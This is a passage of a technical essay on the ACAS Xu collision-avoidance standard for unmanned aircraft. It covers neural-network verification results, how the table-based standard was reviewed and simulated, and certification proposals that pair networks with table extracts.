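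The study used star sets to follow all the positions the ownship could reach from a given starting area. Where the networks could issue more than one advisory within a set, the programs followed each possibility separately. In an extended version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, the starting position could vary by 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other. Two programs, nnenum and NNV, proved the ownship safe in all ten encounters. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours.

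The model issues an advisory every two seconds instead of every second. The two programs also disagreed about the ownship's path in two encounters. In one of these, the intruder overtakes from directly behind, and the ownship's simulated position along one axis differed between the programs by about 240 ft on average and by up to 1,100 ft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from differences in the solvers or in how each program implements the aircraft model. Both programs found this encounter safe, but they were evidently not analysing exactly the same system.

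Bak and Tran co-wrote this study, and a year later they found NMACs with the same five networks. The results are compatible because each of the ten encounters has fixed speeds and headings, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that they did not try to cover the whole state space. The intruder is about twice as fast as the ownship in the study's overtaking encounter (900 ft/s against 463 ft/s), but almost ten times as fast in the failure that Bak and Tran found.

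### Rare failures and average risk

In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the final networks had about as many NMACs as the table, roughly 1.5 per 10,000 encounters. This doesn't contradict Bak and Tran's verdict of "unsafe". A simulation estimates how often NMACs happen across a given mix of encounters, so a rare failure hardly affects the result. Bak and Tran used a worst-case search, which finds a system unsafe if any NMAC is possible under the stated assumptions.

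The simulated NMAC rate was never zero, but the simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, either of which could have caused the NMACs. Bak and Tran showed that the networks' advisories can lead to an NMAC even when neither is present.

To measure how easily random testing would have found the problem, they also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under their ideal conditions, with speeds and directions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch averaged 17 NMACs, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the height difference changing, the rate was about one in 21 million. The slowest intruder in the same-height failures across all 150 million runs flew at 928 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a failure with an intruder at 390 ft/s. These NMAC rates do not apply to real traffic, where speeds and directions are not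 evenly spread.

An average can also obscure danger that the system itself creates, as it did in the overtaking encounter. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without a collision-avoidance system. The system prevents 990 of these but causes five NMACs in other encounters. The total falls from 1,000 to 15, which is an excellent result, but the total alone does not show that five of the 15 would not have happened without the system.

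By contrast, worst-case results don't show how often failures would occur. Bak and Tran do not estimate how large a region of similar encounters surrounds each counterexample, or how often real aircraft would enter it. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. No collision-avoidance system can pass if the intruder may fly faster than the ownship and deliberately steer towards it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method between the two, which uses reinforcement learning to search for a system's most likely failures. The paper compared ACAS X with TCAS, using the probability of an NMAC as the main measure of safety. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, notes that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability give guarantees, because they may not cover every scenario. Stress testing could still show whether failures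 at ordinary speeds, like the one with the slow intruder, are likely enough to matter.

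## What the ACAS Xu standard contains and how it was tested

The collisions that Bak and Tran found came from research networks trained on an early table. Manufacturers selling ACAS Xu equipment must build a different system, specified in DO-386/ED-275, which looks up its scores in tables. Its developers ran it through hundreds of millions of simulated encounters before a joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee approved it in September 2020. Neural networks do not appear in the minutes of that meeting. There is little evidence that aircraft carry the finished system yet.

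### A standard written as code

EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) runs to 1,810 pages in two volumes. Volume I covers the performance of the equipment and the bench tests it must pass. Volume II gives the logic in the programming language Julia, with a commentary. The standard specifies ACAS Xu "at the prescriptive algorithm level", so manufacturers implement the given algorithm instead of designing another that performs equally well. They may choose a different programming language and their own hardware, provided the output is as intended. Where the commentary and the code disagree, EUROCAE treats the code as correct.

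Volume II does not explain how the developers optimised the lookup tables and refers readers to another document. The five horizontal tables that Boniol and colleagues describe as certified take up 4.7 GB in total, or about 10.5 bytes per state, so each of the five scores probably takes two bytes.

The FAA's programme office supplies a test suite to check that a manufacturer has reproduced the system faithfully. According to RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2020), the minutes of the September meeting, the suite has 48 scripts and about 2,600 encounters. The manufacturer runs the input files through its own version and checks that the results match the expected ones within published tolerances. The expected results include tracking reports, advisories and "cost files", which presumably hold the scores. Half of the encounters test how well the tracker recognises that two sensors are reporting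 the same aircraft. Some of the others look odd because the developers designed them to reach a particular branch of the code.

### From sensor reports to a turn and a climb

The pilot of an unmanned aircraft is on the ground and cannot look out of a cockpit window for other traffic, so a detect-and-avoid system uses sensors instead. Its "remain well clear" function suggests changes of course while a conflict is still some way off, and its collision avoidance function gives a direct instruction as a last resort. RTCA's detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, divides these systems into classes. Class 2 systems use separate well-clear software alongside TCAS II, while ACAS Xu, the Class 3 system, handles both functions. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of ACAS Xu* explains that ACAS Xu also protects against aircraft without transponders, which Class 2 collision avoidance does not.

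In ACAS Xu, a surveillance and tracking module first estimates each intruder's position from transponder replies, the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and radar returns. Because anyone with a transmitter can broadcast a false position, the system issues an advisory based on a broadcast position only after a transponder reply or the radar has confirmed it. A threat resolution module then chooses the manoeuvre. Its vertical part produces climbs and descents, and its horizontal part produces turns. The pilot may receive either kind of advisory or both at once, and NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* calls the combination a "blended" advisory. For turns, the finished system gives the pilot a target direction of travel, whereas the prototype networks only choose among turn rates.

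The standard covers en-route flight, not operations around airports, and by default the system issues no advisories below 1,000 ft. An appendix describes four optional changes. One alters the 1,000-ft limit, and another scales the geometry of the encounter to make the system alert earlier or later. The test suite covers none of them, so a manufacturer that adopts one has to make its own safety case.

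The prototype networks approximate only the scores of the horizontal logic. A proof about them, or about the table itself, does not cover the tracker, the vertical logic or the code that combines all the components. The committee's review gives some idea of how much can go wrong in those parts.

### Review and approval

Approval of ACAS Xu was already on RTCA's agenda for 4 June 2020, and the committee approved the final text without opposition at an online meeting on 9 September. By then reviewers had sent in 892 comments. They marked 101 of them high priority, but none of them was a "non-concur", the category for a formal objection.

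RTCA dates its edition of the standard 17 December 2020. EUROCAE's edition is dated 1 December, and EUROCAE announced Volume II on 21 December, but a later EUROCAE list gives 31 March 2021 for both volumes.

The minutes describe 23 changes to the algorithms in response to comments, eleven of which concerned tracking. In one case, the tracker could wrongly separate two sensors' reports of the same aircraft at close range. In another, it lost the match between reports when both aircraft were manoeuvring. Reviewers who had rewritten the code in other languages found rounding problems in a function called WrapToPi, which, judging by its name, converts angles to the range from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran later suspected that the jump between those two values caused a wrong turn in the prototype networks.

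Most of the other 12 changes fixed or adjusted the code around the tables. One corrected how the system looks up values in the table that coordinates turns between two aircraft, and two retuned the online costs. Judging by their descriptions, none of the 23 changes required recomputing a table. Even a complete proof about the stored scores would therefore have missed most of what the reviewers found.

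### What the simulations measured

The main safety measure for a collision-avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system).

If a set of encounters would produce 100 NMACs without the system and three with it, the ratio is 0.03. Aerospace America gives an equivalent figure for the best version of TCAS II when both aircraft carry it.

Michael Owen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who had co-written the 2018 paper on the networks with Julian and Kochenderfer, presented risk ratios for ACAS Xu at the September meeting. Each of his charts summarised 300 million encounters, which the laboratory generated with its own statistical models. The charts varied the ownship's turn rate and acceleration, the pilot's delay, the type of sensor, and whether the intruder also had a collision-avoidance system. The ratio was much lower when both aircraft were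 equipped, because they coordinate their manoeuvres. The risk dipped around a turn rate of 2 degrees per second, so less agile aircraft did not always do worse. Owen attributed the dip to the horizontal logic becoming more sensitive as manoeuvrability falls.

Simulation on this scale can detect quite rare failures. At the rate Bak and Tran measured for the prototype networks with both aircraft at the same height, 300 million encounters would include about 3,400 NMACs. In a realistic traffic model, though, an aircraft flying at 78 mph would seldom meet one flying at 750 mph, as happened in some of their encounters. The risk ratio also does not distinguish NMACs that the system caused from those it failed to prevent.

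The developers also compared ACAS Xu with a Class 2 system made up of TCAS II and DAIDALUS, a NASA program that gives well-clear guidance. Both systems met all the safety guidelines. ACAS Xu had more of the mildest losses of separation but fewer serious ones. The developers accepted this tradeoff because it let the system alert at times that suited pilots and controllers. In one configuration, an NMAC appears from the minutes to have been three times as likely with DAIDALUS as with ACAS Xu.

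The results on alerts were also mixed. When the ownship relied on broadcast positions, ACAS Xu gave far fewer warning alerts per encounter, but a few more of its corrective alerts came late. When it relied on transponder interrogation, it gave slightly more corrective alerts. One study found that these alerts occurred about eight times as often as TCAS II resolution advisories, although Charles Leeper of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told the committee that the two were not directly comparable. Corrective alerts are part of the well-clear function, which TCAS II lacks.

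The charts marked in red or pink every measure on which ACAS Xu did worse than the comparison system, and the team gave a reason why each difference did no harm. With so many measures, some will get worse, and several of the reasons describe sensible trade-offs. But the team came from the two laboratories that had developed the logic. The outside check came from the committee, whose members included the US Navy, NASA, the Air Line Pilots Association and several equipment manufacturers.

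### Encounters chosen to be difficult

Random encounters are mostly easy, so the Applied Physics Laboratory also built sets of hard ones. It added 13 horizontal patterns of parallel and crossing tracks to the vertical patterns from earlier tests, because it also had to evaluate ACAS Xu's turns.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship and one intruder | 13 horizontal and 10 vertical patterns | Fewer NMACs than TCAS II and the Class 2 system in most patterns |
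| Two aircraft coordinating their turns | 13 horizontal patterns | 45.6% fewer NMACs than without coordination; more in two patterns, by 15.9% on average |
| Several aircraft converging | 250,000 encounters in a star pattern and 250,000 in a variant of it | Far fewer NMACs than with TCAS II |
| Dense traffic based on the Los Angeles basin | – | Better than the comparison systems, with some encounters unresolved |
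| Crossing paths, with little ability to climb | 100,000 encounters | NMACs level with TCAS II or lower |
| Ownship with low climb and turn rates | – | Fewer NMACs than the comparison systems in most cases |

The coordination test ignored all vertical advisories, so the 45.6% measures how much coordinated turns help by themselves. In one of the two patterns where coordination did harm, the NMACs were concentrated at speeds below 100 ft/s, which the presenter thought too slow to be realistic. In the other pattern, they were not concentrated at any particular speed.

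One failure among the low-performance aircraft resembles those that Bak and Tran found. The intruder was turning, which made the sensor data noisy, and the ownship turned right and moved closer to it. The presenter gave similar explanations for the other cases in that group and concluded that none was very significant. Bak and Tran's failures occurred with perfect sensors, so the cause was probably different, but a system that uses tables can also turn the ownship towards the intruder.

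Some of the good results came only after the team tuned the system using the same test patterns. An earlier round of tests had shown more borderline cases, and the team adjusted the system's costs until those cases disappeared or shrank. The developers had always meant to use simulation this way, but the final scores partly measure how well the team tuned the system to these patterns. A fresh set of patterns would have been a stricter test.

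"Stress testing" in the minutes refers to these prepared patterns, not to adaptive stress testing, which the minutes do not mention.

Flight tests also shaped the algorithms, according to EUROCAE. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) describes a 2018 series at Griffiss International Airport in New York State, mainly with ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. In a NASA study of how pilots react to the system, sixteen pilots of unmanned aircraft flew simulated conflicts with an early version of ACAS Xu, using either a separate display or one built into the control station. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020) collected the pilots' opinions in questionnaires and interviews. Such studies matter because the simulations behind the standard assume that a pilot responds to an advisory within three or five seconds, and the VCAS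 proof by Julian and Kochenderfer failed when pilots could take up to three seconds.

### Proofs played no visible part

The evidence in the minutes consists of simulations, stress tests, a hazard analysis and test coverage. It includes no formal proof, although researchers had used formal methods on ACAS X and had found the original proposal unsafe. The minutes do not show whether the developers ever changed a table because of such a finding.

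A table makes much of the machinery of Reluplex and its successors unnecessary for checking single decisions. The five horizontal tables together have about 450 million states, and a computer can check the property at each one, as Boniol and colleagues did in 2026. Because inputs are rounded to grid points, there are no values between the entries to check. A table still needs closed-loop analysis, as a network does.

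NASA has used formal proof on related software. Duffy, Balachandran and colleagues describe ICAROUS, a system for autonomous unmanned aircraft, as a collection of formally verified algorithms, including one for avoiding traffic. People wrote these algorithms as explicit rules, so the reasoning behind them can be proved step by step. An optimised table contains millions of numbers and no such reasoning. DAIDALUS also appears in the standards, as what Minghong Wu (2018) calls a reference algorithm. DO-365 sets performance requirements without prescribing any algorithm, so a manufacturer can meet it with other software, whereas equipment that meets DO-386 has to run the prescribed ACAS Xu logic.

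### Standardised, but hardly in service

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is further along with regulators. The FAA issued an approval standard for ACAS Xa equipment in February 2020. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted provisions for it in March 2022, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) made them applicable that November. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, told a workshop for equipment makers that no manufacturer had applied for approval under the FAA standard, more than three years after it was issued. The FAA had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but European rules did not allow ACAS Xa until 2025, so until then a manufacturer could not have sold it for aircraft that fly to Europe.

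Estimates of the safety gain from ACAS Xa vary widely. In 2014, Rosenkrans reported simulations in which the risk of an NMAC was 40% to 60% of the risk with TCAS II. Aerospace America later put the improvement at 40%, and ICAO puts it at about 20%. These figures come from different versions of the system and different sets of encounters, so they do not show that the system became worse.

The ACAS Xu standard is finished, but the system has few visible users. Maggard still listed it among the variants in development in 2023. A draft of the FAA circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* also said that systems advising both turns and climbs were in development, and it did not cover unmanned aircraft. The FAA had published the final version by December 2024, according to NBAA (2024), the US business aviation association.

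Suppliers have prepared for ACAS Xu to some extent. SAE's *ARINC735C 735C Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) defines how the equipment connects to other avionics, and the FAA's *TSO-C212a*, a draft approval standard for airborne radar, includes two classes designed to support it. L3Harris (2021) described its ACAS X products as under development. An undated entry in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Detect and Avoid Solutions & Software* calls a Sagetech system "certifiable", which does not mean it has been certified. None of these documents names an aircraft that flies with ACAS Xu. A few aircraft, particularly military ones, may use it without publicity. The US Navy's Triton programme, for instance, had a representative on the committee.

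Operators are also under little pressure to install ACAS Xu. Collision-avoidance equipment is compulsory only for aircraft of certain kinds and weights, and EUROCAE notes that those rules don't cover most unmanned aircraft. Operators that want a detect-and-avoid system can choose Class 2, for which L3Harris already had a TCAS-based product in 2021.

By mid-2026 RTCA listed ACAS Xu as completed work and ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters and air taxis, as the current project. Members of the RTCA committee also want to change the altitudes below which ACAS Xa issues no resolution advisories (RAs). Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, asked 12 pilots about lowering the limit from 900 to 500 ft on approach and from 1,100 to 400 ft on departure.

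Work on ACAS Xr has produced improvements that ACAS Xu could also use. But according to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025), the FAA programme office lacks the resources to update DO-386 and will only document the changes needed. EUROCAE listed a revised edition, ED-275A, with a target date of 30 June 2026. Recomputing a table may be quick, but rewriting the standard, retesting it and getting a committee to agree take years, whatever form the logic has.

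### Does memory explain the choice?

Julian and colleagues trained the networks to fit into older avionics, and researchers still cite memory as the obstacle. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write that ACAS X cannot run on today's avionics. They estimate that the horizontal table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB.

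The comparison is weaker than it looks because a flight management computer handles navigation and flight planning, while TCAS II has its own computer, as would its successor. For ACAS Xa, the claim conflicts with Aerospace America's account, in which the new system runs on the same components as TCAS II. The developers had prioritized this so that airlines could switch with a software upgrade. Removing duplicate entries had reduced the vertical table from tens of millions of states to 4.5 million.

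The horizontal table did pose a memory problem for anyone who wanted to reuse old hardware. But many unmanned aircraft have no TCAS II computer to reuse, so their manufacturers have to install new equipment anyway and can choose a computer with enough memory. The horizontal tables that Boniol and colleagues used take up 4.7 GB, which is nearly twice the size of the prototype table and about 40 times the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues had in mind. If these are the standard's tables, its developers did not require them to fit in 120 MB.

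The need to save memory therefore explains why researchers built the networks, but not why the standard could do without them. The standard lets each manufacturer choose its own hardware, and the cost of certified memory may still matter in that choice because electronic hardware needs its own approval.

### Rejected, or never proposed?

The September minutes discuss in detail 23 changes and some differences of a few seconds in alert timing, but they do not mention neural networks. "The standard kept lookup tables" can suggest that a committee compared tables with networks and rejected the networks, but the minutes record no such comparison.

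Owen presented part of the evidence for the standard, and according to the minutes, Jessica Lopez, a co-author of the 2016 paper on the networks, ran and reran tests of the tracker. People who had helped create the networks were therefore working on the table-based system four years later, so ignorance doesn't plausibly explain why the networks went unmentioned. Most likely, nobody proposed them for the standard. But the minutes cover only one meeting near the end of the process, and someone may have raised the idea earlier or informally.

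None of the documents gives a reason for preferring tables to networks. When developers explain the advantages of tables, as in Rosenkrans's report, they compare the tables with the rules of TCAS II, which are harder to revise.

Networks would have made revisions slower. They are trained to match the table, so each revision would have required a new table, then about a day of training for the 45 networks, then new checks on how well they matched it. Online costs would have been especially troublesome, because they worked properly only after Julian and colleagues built them into the training. The ACAS Xu team was still changing online costs during the final review, and each change might have meant training the networks again.

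The standard's conformance test is another obstacle to using neural networks. A manufacturer shows that its equipment conforms by reproducing the test suite's expected results. The single large network from 2018 chose a different advisory from its table in about 2% of states. The suite has more than a thousand encounters, each with many decisions, so a network that differed this often would almost certainly depart from the expected results somewhere, even if it were just as safe overall. A method that shrinks the tables without changing any score would avoid this problem.

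According to GlobalSpec's listing, the ACAS Xa standard lets a manufacturer depart from requirements that only reflect the original design if it can show that its own version is equivalent. The standard allows no exceptions to the requirements that make different aircraft's systems work together. A manufacturer might be able to use a neural network under this provision, but it would have to prove the equivalence itself and satisfy DO-178C, the general 2011 standard for aircraft software, which was not written with machine learning in mind.

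Europe is preparing a detect-and-avoid standard. Garfield Dean of EUROCONTROL told the committee in June 2025 that equipment will have to meet performance requirements rather than implement specific code. A neural network would then not have to match a lookup table, but its manufacturer would still have to convince regulators that it performs well enough in encounters that nobody has simulated.

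## Networks backed by table extracts: proposals for certification

The rules for approving aircraft software assume that people wrote it. DO-178C, the general standard, requires developers to link each piece of code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. Because a neural network's weights are learned in training rather than written by people, researchers in France and Germany have proposed a hybrid for collision avoidance. A network replaces most of the lookup table, and the system uses a stored extract of the table, called a safety net, wherever the researchers could not show that the network agrees with the table.

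### Why trained weights fit the rules badly

TCAS II checks whether the time to closest approach falls below a threshold. A reviewer can find the line of code that does this and trace it to a requirement, and a tester can try one encounter on each side of the threshold. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, because code that no test runs might do something the requirements don't call for.

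In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neither check reveals much about a network. If one of a prototype network's 13,305 parameters is 0.37, nobody can point to a requirement that makes it 0.37 rather than 0.38. Every input passes through all the units, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while leaving almost all of the network's behaviour unexamined. Converting a network trained on powerful computers to run on a much smaller computer on the aircraft can also change its outputs slightly.

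A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee set out these problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that the traditional methods are not enough on their own.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to replace line-by-line tracing with "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the training data, the training process and the trained network. Its guidance takes the form of concept papers. Issue 2, from 2024, is the last finished one. Among other things, it asks developers to

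- put a number on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data;
- test the trained network against its requirements, and test it again once it is part of the aircraft's software;
- show that small changes in the input and unusual conditions do not upset it.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues had to match their own work to both versions and found that the main requirements for networks carry over under new numbers. The biggest change is that developers would have to estimate performance on new inputs before testing and confirm it afterwards.

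EASA is developing binding rules separately and published its first proposal in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it gives technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

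The SAE and EUROCAE committee is also writing a standard for developing such systems, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, though StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it as AS6983. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in August 2026.

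The first edition will cover only networks that learn from known answers before they enter service and then stay fixed. The ACAS Xu networks meet that condition, but the edition will also cover nothing above assurance level C. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A system that can turn an aircraft into another one's path would probably belong above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also refuse networks at levels A and B at first, and that it will not lower a network's level because the network is one part of a larger system. An ACAS Xu network would therefore have no established route to approval, even with a perfect proof about its behavior.

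The FAA works case by case. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA approved a paper recording the agreement. The network's purpose resembles that of the ACAS Xu networks, which were also meant to replace a program that needs more resources. But Collins deliberately chose a level D function, where the pilot can ignore a poor suggestion.

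### Dividing the input space into boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, worked out the hybrid for the horizontal logic. Before the system flies, they divide the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. With distance and two angles as inputs, each box has eight corners, and each corner is a grid point with its own best advisory. The network passes the test for a box if

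N(box) ⊆ T(box),

where N(box) is the set of advisories the network can issue anywhere in the box and T(box) is the set that the table allows there. If all eight corners call for a strong left turn, the network must choose strong left throughout the box. If five corners call for strong left and three for clear of conflict, either is acceptable at any point inside.

The safety net stores the boxes that fail. In flight, a check module first checks whether the measurement lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table extract. Otherwise, it runs the network.

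The team first tested the boxes with DeepPoly, a fast program that computes limits on a network's outputs. Where those limits were too loose to settle the question, the team used Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each type of network, and the other two took 48 to 63 hours. Most of the slow cases were those where the system orders a turn, because competing advisories have similar scores there.

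Damour and colleagues kept the problem small by setting τ to zero and fixing the speeds at 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder. This left 304,000 boxes. Letting both speeds vary would raise the count to 36.8 million, 121 times as many, which is consistent with a table that has 12 values, and so 11 intervals, for each speed. At the same rate, the slower solvers would take eight to ten months, though many computers could share the work. Including other values of τ would add more boxes.

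The team justified the fixed speeds by saying that they are usually the worst case and that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies slower. But the design is supposed to reproduce the table, and similar decisions may still differ in ways that only checks at the other speeds can find. The team's argument might be reasonable for a design that only had to be safe on average.

### Agreement where it matters

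Damour and colleagues trained and tested on the whole table, whereas most machine-learning projects hold back some data to test a network on unseen cases. They encouraged overfitting because the task was to memorise a known function. Like Julian and colleagues before them, they had trouble with sudden jumps in the scores. At distances below 5,000 ft, the cost of "clear of conflict" rises quickly from 0 to 15,000, with another 4,000 added if the previous advisory was a turn.

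Christensen and colleagues compared networks with six layers of 50 units each and networks whose layers shrink towards the output. They report 95.4% agreement with the table for the equal layers and 95.8% for the shrinking ones. Agreement fell as the distance shrank, so these averages overstate how well the networks perform at short distances. At distances beyond 10,000 ft, clear of conflict is the right answer in 95% of cases, so a network that always gave that answer would do well there. Below 5,000 ft, it is right in only 15% of cases.

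In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, so a network that passes the box test always gives the same advisory as the table there. In the other 13%, the network can pass even if it gives a different advisory from the one at the nearest corner. Damour and colleagues claim that the hybrid's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but their test doesn't establish this for those boxes.

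### Three megabytes or two hundred?

Later papers give conflicting figures for the memory this design needs, from 65 MB to 218 MB. Christensen and colleagues cite 122 MB for the networks with equal layers and 218 MB for those with shrinking layers.

The network dimensions in the 2021 paper imply a much smaller number. The networks with equal layers have the same shape as the prototype networks, so 45 of them take up 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter. For the smaller of the two designs with shrinking layers, which has layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units, 45 networks take up 2.1 MB. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the paper, told a conference in Toulouse that networks cut the memory from 4 GB to 3 MB.

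The 2021 paper also lists the original 45 prototype networks at 150 MB, although their parameters take up the same 2.4 MB. The larger figures seem to include more than the parameters, perhaps because of an inefficient file format, so about 3 MB is the more reliable figure for the networks alone.

The safety net's size is less certain because the published figures differ. The 2021 text gives 974 kB for a Reluplex-type network and about 4 kB for each of the team's two preferred designs, whereas Christensen and colleagues cite 162 kB and 39 kB. Each stored box takes 24 bytes, enough for two opposite corners with three coordinates each, so 974 kB is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total, and 4 kB is about 170.

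All of these sizes are small compared with the networks, but they leave out the space needed for the table's scores, since the 24 bytes record only where a box lies. They also cover only one pair of speeds. If each of the 121 speed combinations needed 162 kB, the safety net would take up nearly 20 MB for a single value of τ.

### The argument for a regulator

Damour and colleagues built an assurance case for the design. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence, and theirs has about 120 elements. One claim is that the developers have found and dealt with every situation in which the network is unreliable. The box tests provide the evidence, and the system deals with those situations by switching to the table extract.

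The case also includes "defeaters", reasons why a conclusion might be false. One defeater is that matching a standardised table may not be enough, because nobody can follow how the network reaches its answers. The team responded with simulations that compare the hybrid with the table over whole encounters.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, developed this into reusable patterns in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* and applied them to ACAS Xu. Each pattern sets out how a type of evidence from a network's development could support an objective in the coming SAE and EUROCAE standard. Some of the researchers sat on the standard's committee, but they call their work a free interpretation of its draft and warn that parts may have to change. The work was a trial run for certification, and no authority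 has ruled on it.

A regulator might be most concerned that the safety net doesn't check the network's advisories during flight. Its check module examines only the input. If a memory fault changes a weight, or engineers make a mistake when converting the network for the aircraft's computer, the system will still issue whatever the damaged network produces for any measurement outside the stored boxes. The safety net covers only the disagreements that the developers found beforehand, in the undamaged network.

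### The German study

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, the open-source stand-ins for ACAS X. Unlike the earlier team, they published their code and used single grid points instead of boxes. They ran each network on every point in the table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network's output was wrong.

HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, about 2.2 million in total. VCAS has nine networks with about 4.1 million points each, or 36.5 million in total. The researchers tried 120 designs, varying the number of layers, the units per layer, the activation function and the form of the training target, and trained each design five times per network.

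Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. More units brought little gain and made results less consistent between training runs. ReLU did better than LeakyReLU and GELU, two newer activation functions that often beat it elsewhere. The researchers think ReLU's sharp corner suits a table where the advisory changes abruptly.

The final HCAS networks have three layers of 100 units and match the table's advisory at 99.65% of grid points on average. The VCAS networks have five layers of 100 units and average 97.77%. This reverses the earlier comparison of designs, in which VCAS networks made far fewer errors than HCAS networks. The earlier comparison used medians rather than averages, so one or two poor VCAS networks could explain the reversal, but the study does not confirm this.

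The researchers suspect that the HCAS errors come from the jump between bearings of −180 and 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran blamed for a wrong turn by the prototype networks. The researchers suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself. At the jump in Bak and Tran's encounter, the sine would have changed only from −0.012 to 0.010, and the cosine would have stayed at almost exactly −1.

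Networks trained only to predict the best-scoring advisory made far fewer errors than networks trained to predict every advisory's score, especially when the networks were small. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tried the simpler training target on only one network design.

Dropping the scores does no harm in the study's use of HCAS and VCAS, where there is only one intruder and the system knows its exact position. ACAS Xu, however, has to add up and adjust the scores before it chooses an advisory, which it cannot do if a network outputs only "strong left". The 2021 networks learn scores, but the box test they pass checks only their advisories, so their scores, once added up, could still favour a different advisory from the table's.

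### Between the grid points

Agreement at every grid point does not determine what a network does in between. Take an invented table with a single input, the distance to the intruder, and grid points at 3,000 and 4,000 ft. The table calls for a turn at both. A network decides by computing

m(x) = |x − 3,500| / 100 − 2,

and turns if m is positive. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value. At 3,000 ft and at 4,000 ft, m is 3, so the network turns, agrees with the table and passes the test. At 3,500 ft, m is −2 and the network issues clear of conflict. It is wrong everywhere between 3,300 and 3,700 ft, and the safety net holds nothing for those distances because no grid point failed.

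Rounding the input solves this. If the sensors report 3,420 ft, the system rounds to 3,000 ft before it queries either the safety net or the network, and the network advises a turn. The network never receives an input between the grid points, so its output there doesn't matter. Christensen and colleagues' guarantee holds only with this rounding.

The other solution is a box test, in which Reluplex would search the whole interval from 3,000 to 4,000 ft, find the fault at 3,500 ft, and send the interval to the safety net. The network could then accept unrounded measurements everywhere else.

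The real grids have wide gaps. HCAS bearings are 9 degrees apart, so at a distance of 15,000 ft, neighbouring grid positions are about 2,360 ft apart. The last two distances in the grid are 48,000 and 56,000 ft, which leaves a gap of 8,000 ft.

Rounding a network's inputs removes the smooth boundaries that Julian and colleagues credited with some earlier alerts. Whether rounding also reproduces the table depends on how the table handles measurements between its points. The prototype table used the nearest grid point, so the rounded hybrid matches it everywhere. Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding points. An advisory that comes second at every corner of a box could then win in the middle, and neither the grid-point test nor the 2021 box test would reproduce it.

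### The table as the specification

Damour and colleagues object that the ten Reluplex properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and would not be enough for certification. In their approach, the table is the requirement, and the only property to prove is that the hybrid agrees with it.

Full equality between the hybrid and the tables would carry over to the closed loop, which single-decision properties leave open. If two systems issue the same advisory for every measurement, the aircraft moves the same way, so the next measurement and every later advisory are also the same. The results of the hundreds of millions of simulated encounters behind the standard would therefore apply to the hybrid without a rerun.

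A hybrid would also reproduce the table's faults. The HCAS tables in the German study assume that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, but Julian and Kochenderfer could prove HCAS safe only with a slightly slower intruder. Even a hybrid that matched the equal-speed table perfectly would therefore be reproducing a table that nobody has proved safe.

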